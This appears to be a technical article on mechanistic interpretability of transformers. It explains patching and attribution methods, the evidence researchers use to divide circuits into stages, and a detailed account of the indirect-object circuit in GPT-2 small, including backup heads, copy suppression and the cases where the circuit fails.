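# Functional decomposition of multi-layer circuits in transformer language models

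## Circuits, stages and hubs, and how they are measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Almost all large language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still study because of its size, has 12 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Training sets the numerical weights in those layers, and nobody specifies what each part is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out afterwards, usually by studying circuits. A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces much of one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence.

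Circuits often run through many layers, and researchers tend to describe them as a series of steps. For example, some components detect that a word has occurred before, later ones use that signal to steer a choice, and the last ones write the answer. Dividing a circuit in this way is called functional decomposition. It raises the questions of what evidence justifies a boundary between two steps, and how a single feature affects the rest of a circuit when it connects to a large share of it. The answers depend heavily on how researchers measure a connection.

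### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. Each token position has a residual stream, which starts as this vector. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What layer 3 adds stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it, so layer 3 can affect layer 20 directly.

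A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head moves information from some token positions to others. The head computes a query at the receiving position, and a key and a value at every position that could supply information. It scores how well the query matches each key, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights determine how much of each position's value the head copies. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately.

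After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary; the higher the logit, the more probable the token. Since the stream is a sum, the logit is a sum too, apart from a normalising factor. Direct logit attribution uses this to credit each component with the part of the score it wrote directly. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested this on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. The summed contributions of all components matched the model's own score with a mean error of 0.045 nats (a nat is a unit of natural-log probability). The method measures direct contributions accurately but misses any effect a component has through other components. In the same model, the heads that fetch the answer write little of it directly, and heads in the last six layers write most of it, using what the earlier heads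 collected.

### Circuits and features

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) treat a model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the flow of information between them. They define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, and knock out everything else to see what the subgraph computes alone. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a more cautious working definition, in which a circuit is a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. Under this definition, one behaviour can have several circuits.

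The nodes may be whole heads and MLPs, or something finer. Individual neurons inside an MLP make poor nodes because each tends to respond to many unrelated things, probably because models represent far more concepts than they have neurons. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, set out the usual remedy, which is to train a second network, a sparse dictionary, on the model's activations. It takes an activation vector h and computes

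z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), and then h̃ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where f allows no negative values and h̃ should come close to a target vector. The vector z is much longer than h, often 32 times or more, and training pushes almost all its entries to zero on any given token. Each entry is a feature. Its row in W_enc is the direction it reads, and its column in W_dec is the direction it writes. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild the vector it took in. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and tries to produce that MLP's output, so it can stand in for the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

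People then label features by looking at the texts that activate them most, and the labels are rough. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) could check their labels unusually well for two-digit addition by plotting a feature's activity over all 10,000 sums. They found numerous mistakes in labels based on text examples alone. For example, a feature they had labeled "the sum ends in 5" actually detected a 6 being added to a 9.

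### Stages, gates and hubs

A stage is a group of components in a circuit that do the same job and pass their result to a later group. Gao and Gao's circuit, which labels sentences by analogy with examples in the prompt, shows why stages are defined by job rather than by layer. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the heads that store information about the examples lie in layers 10 to 23, and the heads that gather an on-switch signal lie in layers 20 to 23. The heads that look up the answer start at layer 21, and a group that pushes against the most recent label occupies layers 22 to 34. All four ranges include layer 22, so dividing the circuit there would split all four groups.

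A gate is a component whose state determines whether a later stage acts. An active gate can turn the later stage on, as the on-switch in Gao and Gao's circuit does for the lookup, or block it. Ameisen and colleagues report a blocking gate in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar people and things suppress a set of "can't answer" features and so block a refusal to answer.

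"Hub" can mean three things.

- A hub may send to many others. The direction in the residual stream that carries the on-switch signal in Gao and Gao acts on about ninety heads.
- A hub may receive from many others. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found general "harmful requests" features whose inputs come from features for many specific categories of harm.
- A hub may recur in the circuits of many prompts. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found a small set of very frequently active features in the last layers that help determine which language the model writes. By intervening on them, they could suppress one language and substitute another.

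A feature can have some of these properties without the others. A feature with many inputs may have little influence on anything after it, and one that appears for every prompt may only reflect something all the prompts share, such as being arithmetic problems. Counting connections can therefore suggest which features to test experimentally, but it establishes little without those experiments.

Stages also differ from two coarser descriptions of depth. One is the band of layers. Harrasse and colleagues measured how evenly each feature's activity spreads over five languages. In the 12-layer models they trained, features in the early and late layers tended to be specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were shared by several. Their 4-layer models lacked this pattern. Such a band describes an average over many features and texts, so it doesn't show which of those features take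 part in a given behaviour.

The other is the model-wide phase. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used a trained probe to decode a next-token prediction from every layer of several open models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Almost 80% of those early predictions changed by the last layer. On multiple-choice questions, the models first moved all the permitted answers to the top of the ranking, usually within the first half of the layers, and selected one later. To test this causally, they took the activation at the answer position from a sentiment-labelling prompt and inserted it into the run of a question with options A to D. When they inserted it at an early layer, the model still output one of the letters, but at a late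 layer it output "positive" or "negative".

That is good evidence for a change of phase. But because the insertion replaces the entire residual stream at one position, it cannot show which components collect and which choose. A circuit may have three stages within one phase, or a single stage that spans two phases.

### Activation patching

The basic experiment on a circuit replaces an activation in one run of a model with its value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Take the first as the clean prompt and the second as the corrupted one, and score each run by the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Suppose that the clean run scores 3 and the corrupted run scores −1. Now run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component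 with the value it had in the clean run, and let all later layers compute as usual. If the score comes out at 2, the patch has recovered

(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4,

or 75% of the difference between the prompts. Patching from clean to corrupted, or denoising, tests whether the component's clean state is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

Noising, the reverse of denoising, tests whether a component is necessary by copying its corrupted value into the clean run and measuring the effect on the score. Suppose that for the same component the score falls only from 3 to 2.5, a loss of 0.5 out of 4, or 12.5%. Both results are expected if another component can supply the same information when this one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such a pair of components to an OR gate, because denoising either one restores the output, while noising only one has no effect. In an AND gate, the output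 needs both inputs, so noising either input breaks the output, but denoising only one does not restore it. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss half of a circuit without any sign that something is missing.

OR-type redundancy is common and is called backup behaviour, in which some heads take over a job when the usual heads fail. Sufficiency tests can also mislead, because a late component in its clean state already contains the results of all the earlier steps that feed it. Restoring that component can therefore restore the answer even though the earlier steps are essential.

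Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so its findings depend on which prompts are paired. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with the Louvre prompt identifies the parts that handle the landmark. Pairing it with an Italian version of itself would identify the parts that register the language. Neither comparison would pick out components that respond in the same way to both prompts.

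Ablation removes a component's contribution without a second prompt. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, an arbitrary value that later layers may never have received in training. Wang and colleagues found it noisy and preferred mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set matters. For a task of choosing between two names, they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the task's own sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice.

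The choice of score can also distort results. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit differences because components add to logits. A component that adds 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the token's starting probability.

### Attribution patching and its errors

Activation patching needs a run of the model for every component, and a model may have millions of features. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, the rate at which the score changes as an activation changes:

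estimated effect = (change in activation) × (gradient of the score with respect to that activation).

For vectors, the product is a dot product, which Zhang and Wang (2026) write in *When Attribution Patching Lies* as Δ̂ = ∇M · δ, where M is the score and δ is the difference between the two activations. The estimate assumes that the score changes at its starting rate all along δ.

The assumption fails when a later component has a threshold. Suppose the component responds only when an activation a exceeds 2, so that the score is max(0, a − 2), and that a is 1 in the corrupted run and 5 in the clean run. Patching the clean value into the corrupted run raises the score from 0 to 3. But the gradient at a = 1 is zero, because a small increase leaves the activation below the threshold, so the estimate is 4 × 0 = 0 and misses the effect. Patching in the opposite direction, from 5 to 1, lowers the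 score by 3, but the gradient at a = 5 is 1, so the estimate is −4 and overstates the effect.

The linear estimate can fail as badly on smooth functions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a case in which a function changes by about 0.993 while its gradient at the input is about 0.034. In transformers, the attention softmax often causes this error. When it is saturated, with nearly all the weight on one position, small changes in a query or key barely affect it, but large ones can. *AtP* (2024) reports many such false negatives among queries and keys, and reduces them by recomputing the attention weights exactly and applying the linear estimate only to what comes after. *AtP* concerns single components, but estimates for edges can also be inaccurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for the edges of a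 circuit and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice the true effect.

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component. They expand the true effect to second order, which adds the term ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. They use the size of this term relative to the estimate to flag estimates that may be unreliable, and they add the term to the estimate as a correction. Their multi-step version, which computes gradients at several points between the two activations, cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

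Neither correction is enough in the threshold example. At a = 1 the second derivative is also zero, so the simple correction changes nothing. The multi-step version with four steps gives 2, still short of 3. Zhang and Wang's theory assumes a smooth score, and they leave the error from hard thresholds inside learned features to later work. Those thresholds matter when a circuit's nodes are features and some of them act as gates. As of November 2026, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still cites the adequacy of the first-order estimate as an open problem. Attribution patching is useful for shortlisting components, but supporting a claim about a particular component requires running the actual patch.

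### Path patching and holding a component fixed

Patching a component changes everything after it. If patching A changes the model's output, A may act through a later component B, or it may write to the model's output directly while B reads A's output and adjusts the result. Ordinary patching does not distinguish between these cases.

Wang and colleagues devised path patching to tell such cases apart. It takes four runs:

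1. Record all activations on the original prompt.
2. Record them on an altered prompt.
3. Run the original prompt with the sending head set to its altered value and every other attention head frozen at its original value. Record what the receiving component would now take in.
4. Run the original prompt once more with only that recorded input inserted at the receiver, and let everything after it compute as usual.

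The change in the final score measures the connection from sender to receiver. MLPs between the two run normally in the third step, so "direct" here means that no other attention head lies between them. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the idea to arbitrary sets of paths by giving each path its own copy of the input. It also relates the result to the path-specific effect, which Judea Pearl had defined in the statistical theory of causation.

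The effect can be called "direct" because the other components are frozen. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that leaves them free, so its score includes routes from sender to receiver through intermediate components. The paper states that this score does not establish direct communication between two heads. Two diagrams with the same arrows may therefore be based on different measurements.

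A related test measures how much of an earlier component's effect passes through a later one. One patches the earlier component while holding the later one at its value from the unpatched run. Any effect that remains must bypass the later component. Gao and Gao applied this test to a pair of heads in layers 22 and 23 that compute the category of the sentence to be labelled. Patching the pair from a prompt with a sentence of the other category changed the score by −0.53 nats. The change was only −0.14 when the attention queries of layers 24 to 29 were held fixed, so about three quarters of the effect passed through those queries. It was −0.04 when the queries of layers 24 to 35 were held fixed.

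Remainders of this sort cannot always be read as shares of a whole, because the effects that pass through different components can add up to more than the total. When Gao and Gao held only the late MLPs fixed, the effect grew to −0.66, because those MLPs normally counteract the pair.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph estimates all the direct connections between features on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it in four steps.

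1. They substitute a transcoder for the MLPs. The transcoder's output never matches the MLPs perfectly, so they add the missing part back as "error nodes", which have outputs but no explanation.
2. They freeze the attention weights and the normalising factors at the values that the model computed on this prompt. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a plain weighted sum of the outputs of earlier nodes.
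3. They compute each edge as the source feature's activation times the match between what the source writes and what the target reads.
4. They prune. For each node they add up its influence on the output along all paths, and keep the nodes and edges that account for most of it.

An invented example with three-dimensional vectors shows the third step. A source feature has activation 4 and writes the direction (0.5, 0, 1). The target reads the direction (1, 2, 0.5). The match is 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 1, so if both features sit at the same token, the edge is 4 × 1 = 4. If the source sits at an earlier token instead, and one head carries its output across, scaled by an attention weight of 0.5 but otherwise unchanged, the edge is 4 × 0.5 × 1 = 2. If a second source then contributes −0.5, the target's total input is 1.5, so the target is active if its threshold is 1.

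Because attention is frozen, the weight of 0.5 enters that sum as a constant, and the graph doesn't show what produced it. Suppose a third feature had raised the weight from 0.1 to 0.5 by changing the head's query. Without that feature, the first edge would have been 0.4 and the target's input −0.1. The target would then have been inactive, so its activation depended on the third feature, but the graph has no edge for that feature.

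In one real case from Ameisen and colleagues, a model that reads "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to what followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph shows only that the first "Sally" led to the second. In another, a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" in the list and leaves out how the model picked 1945. How much is lost varies with the task. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that freezing attention weights preserved 0.90 of the effect of swapping a whole activation state. But the on-switch in Gao and Gao's circuit works by shifting attention, so a graph of this type could not contain its main effect. Gates may therefore be more common than attribution graphs suggest.

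The standard graph also omits inactive features, so a suppressed feature does not appear unless a researcher adds it by hand. Pruning at the default setting then cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the behaviour explained by about 20%. On one prompt about an acronym, it left 55 nodes. Researchers usually merge similar features into supernodes before they draw the final diagram.

The edges are exact for the substitute network but may not hold for the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the model itself, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they perturbed both networks in the same way, the responses were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers, so long chains of edges deserve less trust than short ones. Each graph also covers only one prompt. A review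 by researchers from five organisations, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes such graphs as "execution traces" that can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds in general.

### Evidence for a boundary between stages

Five kinds of evidence can support a boundary between consecutive stages: layer order, token position, response to a contrast between prompts, the sign of the effect, and mediation.

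Layer order is the easiest evidence of stages to obtain, and the weakest. Within one pass through the model at a given token, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, and heads in the same layer cannot feed each other. Layer order can therefore rule out a proposed connection between two components, but it cannot confirm one, because many components in the right order are unrelated. Counting stages by layer can also give different answers for the same model, depending on the tool. For one prompt that links capitals to countries, Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven successive "Copenhagen" features when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed all seven into features at layer 1.

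Token position is more informative, because only attention moves information between tokens. If patching one token has an effect up to a certain layer and patching another has an effect from that layer on, some attention head must have moved the information from the first token to the second. Gao and Gao saw part of this pattern in Llama-3.2-3B when they patched the tokens that hold the example labels. Information about the example sentences mattered at those tokens in the middle layers and hardly at all before or after, which is consistent with the information being written to those tokens and later read from them.

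Researchers can distinguish groups of components by the information they carry by changing parts of the prompt one at a time and checking whether the same components respond. This requires a control, because any change of wording has some effect. When Gao and Gao replaced an example sentence with another of the same category and length, the score changed by only 0.08 nats, so they could attribute the much larger effect of changing the category to the category itself.

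The sign of an effect can distinguish components that otherwise look alike. Wang and colleagues found some heads that attend to the correct name and promote it, and others that attend to it but lower its score. Treating them as one group would average out both effects. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that leaving out the opposing heads is also misleading, because a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may reproduce the full score and appear complete. Opposite signs do not show that one group acts before the other, since the two may work in parallel.

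Mediation comes closest to the definition of a stage because it directly tests whether one group passes its effect on through another. If holding the later group fixed removes most of the earlier group's effect, the earlier group works through the later one. But the result depends on which groups the researcher chose, and a large enough set of later components will intercept almost any effect. The test therefore needs a comparison with random components from the same layers. In Gao and Gao's experiment, the pair of heads changed the score by 0.53 nats, while random pairs changed it by less than 0.05.

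## Choosing the right name: the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped in 2022 is the standard example of a behaviour divided into stages. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it outputs the indirect object, "Mary". A simple way to find the right name is to list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does something close to this, with different attention heads carrying out each step.

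GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. The difference between the two logits averaged 3.56, and most of the experiments use this difference as their score.

### One sentence through the circuit

Five token positions matter in the example: "Mary", the first "John", "went" right after it, the second "John", and the final "to", where the model predicts the next word. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from 0, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

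The circuit first detects that "John" is repeated. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write information about its position. Induction heads obtain the same information in two steps. First, previous-token heads record at "went" that the preceding token was "John". Induction heads, which attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, can then find "went" from the second "John".

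At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) attend to the second "John" and copy what the earlier heads wrote there. This changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to both occurrences of "John" and more to "Mary". The name movers copy the attended name into the output.

In the last column of the table below, an effect on queries or keys changes where the later head attends, and an effect on values changes what it copies.

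| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | keys of the induction heads |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | second "John" | first "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads (0.10: keys) |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | second "John" | "went" | values of the S-inhibition heads (5.8, 5.9: keys) |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | queries of the name movers |
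| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | output: raises "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | output: lowers "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | output, mainly when the name movers are missing |

### Tracing backwards from the output

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find these classes, in roughly the reverse order. For each sentence, they made an altered version with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and there is no right answer. They replaced one head's output along a single route with its output from the altered sentence and measured the change in the logit difference.

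They first patched the direct path from each head at the final token to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the score sharply. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so these two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

The three positive heads gave the indirect object 59% of their attention on average, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (correlation above 0.81). The researchers used the weights to calculate what each head would write if it attended to only one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

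The researchers next looked for what directs the name movers to "Mary". The name movers' values seemed only to copy names, and the researchers expected the keys to carry little information about the task because the name comes so early in the sentence. (Later work found that the keys do matter for some sentences.) So the researchers patched the routes into the queries, and four heads had notably large effects: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention towards the first "John".

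These S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues separated the two by inserting the heads' outputs from sentences in which only one signal had changed. With both signals intact, the score was 3.55. Random names in the same positions lowered it to 2.45. The right name with reversed positions lowered it to −0.99, which means that the model now preferred "John". A simple sum fits all six combinations they tried, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline score:

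logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name.

Each signal counts as +1 when correct and −1 when reversed, and the name signal counts as 0 when the names are unrelated. The position signal therefore matters more than twice as much as the name signal.

Patching the values that the S-inhibition heads read at the second "John" identified two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Patching the S-inhibition heads' keys added heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, whose attention is less focused. Finally, patching the induction heads' keys at "went" identified the previous-token heads.

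Another experiment tested whether the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal. Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences with altered positions lowered the score by at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. This is good evidence for a boundary between detecting the repetition and suppressing attention to it, since it identifies what one stage passes to the next. Layer order alone would not have shown the boundaries here, because the duplicate-token heads (layers 0 and 3) interleave with the previous-token heads (layers 2 and 4).

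### How much the 26 heads account for

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, each at one token position, which amounts to 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Wang and colleagues tested it by mean-ablating all the other pairs while leaving the MLPs running. They did not study the MLPs closely, although the task depends on them, since removing all but the first MLP lowered the score to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes how information moves between tokens but leaves much of what happens to it at each token unexplained.

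"Interpretability in the Wild" sets three criteria for evaluating the circuit. One is faithfulness, meaning that the circuit alone performs like the model. The circuit scored 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's score.

Completeness asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. If a model has two redundant mechanisms, a circuit with only one of them can still be perfectly faithful. The researchers therefore removed the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the model M, and compared the scores F:

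incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

The difference was small when K was a random set of the circuit's heads or a whole class. But when the researchers searched for sets that made the difference as large as possible, they found values of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what was missing.

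The minimality test checks whether every head is needed. Removing each one changed the score by at least 1% of its original value, though for many heads this effect appeared only after removing others that could compensate for their loss.

A smaller circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. It had only 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, yet its score was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. But it failed the completeness tests with random sets and whole classes of heads, which the full circuit passed. Both circuits did badly in the search for worst cases. All these tests also keep every outgoing connection of a selected head. Makou and colleagues found, for a copying task, that this can make a circuit look more faithful than its selected edges are.

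### Backup heads and negative heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Heads that had contributed little before now wrote the answer, and the two negative heads suppressed it less.

They labelled eight of the compensating heads as backup name movers, using an arbitrary threshold and leaving out heads that already belonged to another class. Four of the eight behave much like name movers even in the intact model. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit for that name.

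Backup heads make ablation understate the importance of the heads they replace. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and later heads add an extra 1.5 when it is ablated. Ablating the head then lowers the difference by only 0.5. Path patching from the head straight to the logits would give the full 2, because it holds the other heads at their original values. Judged by ablation alone, the three name movers together would account for only 5% of the score, even though they have the strongest positive direct effects in the intact model.

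Such compensation, or self-repair, also occurs outside this task. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of general text. For many heads in the later layers, the model made up part of the effect lost through ablation, but rarely all of it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the cause, therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

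Part of the self-repair in GPT-2 small comes from the negative heads. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that when earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, one of these heads, 10.7, attends back to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely.

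In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and suppresses it. Without the name movers, 10.7 has much less to suppress. If a negative head's contribution goes from −1.5 to −0.3, it restores 1.2 to the score without promoting the answer. By this measure, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair to 10.7 and 11.10 together. The backup heads instead start to promote the name themselves.

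Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, repeated the experiment by patching each head's output at the final token, and recovered the three name movers as the heads with the largest positive effects. The paper also reports a strong negative effect for head 10.7, but calls it "the backup head". That label is wrong under the original classification, which lists 10.7 as a negative name mover and not among the eight backup heads. The confusion may arise because Wang and colleagues found that the direct effect of 10.7 turned positive after they ablated the name movers. In the intact model, where Munigety measured its effect, 10.7 lowers the score of the right answer.

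The repetition mostly confirms the last stage. Its paired prompts had different names in the same order, so the position signal, the stronger of the two signals from the S-inhibition heads, was identical in both and patching could not test it.

### Sentences on which the circuit fails

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict when the model would make errors. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

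In that test, the model fails as expected from the circuit, but the circuit and the model can also disagree. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the worst disagreements by combining 1,000 task sentences with 1,000 altered ones, which supplied the activations for everything outside the circuit. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, which is zero when the predictions are identical. It averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64 in the worst case, compared with 2.09 and 5.31 for a published circuit that completes a range of years.

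The circuit often did worst on sentences involving a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. Their test is harsher than the original because the altered sentences could have a different object and place, so the components outside the circuit supplied misleading content instead of a neutral average. Still, the sentences were all ordinary examples of the task, and the data included only eight objects.

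The model's errors are a stricter test, because an accurate circuit should give the wrong answer on those sentences too. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, collected 884 errors from 100,000 sentences. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the errors, the circuit chose the right name. Narrow margins alone do not explain the low agreement on errors, because the circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9% of correct answers with equally narrow margins.

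Zhang and colleagues then searched for what was missing and added heads at 63 further positions. This raised agreement on the errors in a new test set from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. With random additions of similar structure, agreement on the errors reached at most 41.3%.

The researchers traced the 137 new errors and found that most ran through the circuit's existing stages. When they inserted the changed output of the S-inhibition heads into the name movers' queries in the original circuit, the circuit gave the wrong name in 120 cases. Part of the change came from the object in the sentence. Changing only the information about that object, for instance from a bone to a snack, restored the right answer in 107 cases. In 68 of those, the correction disappeared when the researchers held the S-inhibition outputs fixed, so it had worked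 through those heads.

A smaller effect ran through the name movers' keys at the right name, the route that Wang and colleagues had set aside. Five heads in layer 0 help shape those keys, and restoring the changed keys alone reproduced 35 of the errors. The results support the boundary between S-inhibition and name-moving, but show that the original circuit leaves out some inputs to both stages.

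### Other word orders and other models

Wang and colleagues averaged over many sentences, which can hide differences between them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each sentence. The method starts from a head that attends strongly to some token and splits that attention into contributions from earlier components, each along one direction in the residual stream. It removes the largest contributions until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions count as the causes of the attention, and the method repeats these steps for the heads that produced them.

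In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to whether the right name came first ("Mary and John") or second ("John and Mary"). In the similarly small Pythia-160M, they grouped by wording instead. GPT-2 small's name mover 9.9 is a hub in the sense that it appears in both groups, but the signals it receives at the final token point in partly opposite directions.

When the right name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the match makes head 9.9 attend to the right name. When the right name comes first, 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. In the three-step procedure, the model only excludes the repeated name, but these traces suggest that it also selects the right name by its place in the pair, at least in one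 word order.

The labels are tentative because a language model wrote them and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a label that passed a statistical test. Makou and colleagues, who call these groups "prompt families", also found that circuits with different connections can do the same computation. The difference in the signals reaching 9.9 is therefore better evidence of a second mechanism than the grouping itself.

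Circuits also change during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the task through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, as the models learned the task or just before. Later, some heads lost their role and others took it over, while the overall algorithm remained the same. The algorithm was also similar across model sizes, although larger models used more components.

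This supports defining a stage by its function, since the function can persist while the heads that perform it change. However, copy-suppression heads have a different effect in the Pythia models, where they help with the task. By the time these heads act, the model already strongly predicts both names, and the heads push down the more frequent one, which is the wrong answer. "Negative" thus describes the effect of such heads on this task in GPT-2 small, and the same mechanism can have the opposite effect elsewhere.

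### What the heads do on ordinary text

Wang and colleagues named the heads after their roles in one kind of sentence. They tested some of those roles on repeated sequences of random tokens, where names and grammar play no part. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest induction heads. Of the three duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 3.0 kept their role but 0.10 did not. In ordinary text, 0.10 mostly attends to the current token, and it attends to an earlier occurrence when that token is a repeated name.

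The name movers do more than move names. Most of them, and most of the backup heads, also helped predict the next token in the random sequences, which contained no names. The negative heads again made the right answer less likely, as some heads do in Gao and Gao's sentence-labelling circuit.

The fullest evidence concerns head 10.7. McDougall and colleagues sampled web text from the 5% of cases where the head most improved the model's predictions, and 80% of the samples were examples of copy suppression. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. The way it reduces the model's preference for the right name is therefore one instance of a general function that usually improves predictions.

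In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found similar mismatches in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They examined heads that earlier studies had described on narrow tasks. One head, known for measuring the width of a line of text, also linked the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and linked the parts of long words when it processed ordinary text. Another, known for selecting the answer to a multiple-choice question, seems to have a single, more general function of retrieving whatever content the model is about to repeat.

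None of these are heads from the name circuit, but they show two ways a label can be too narrow. Like the answer-selection head, head 10.7 has one broad function that includes the narrow task. It is less clear which description fits the name movers. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues noted that nobody had yet worked out what name movers do across ordinary text.

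## Abstract rules: abstraction, induction and retrieval

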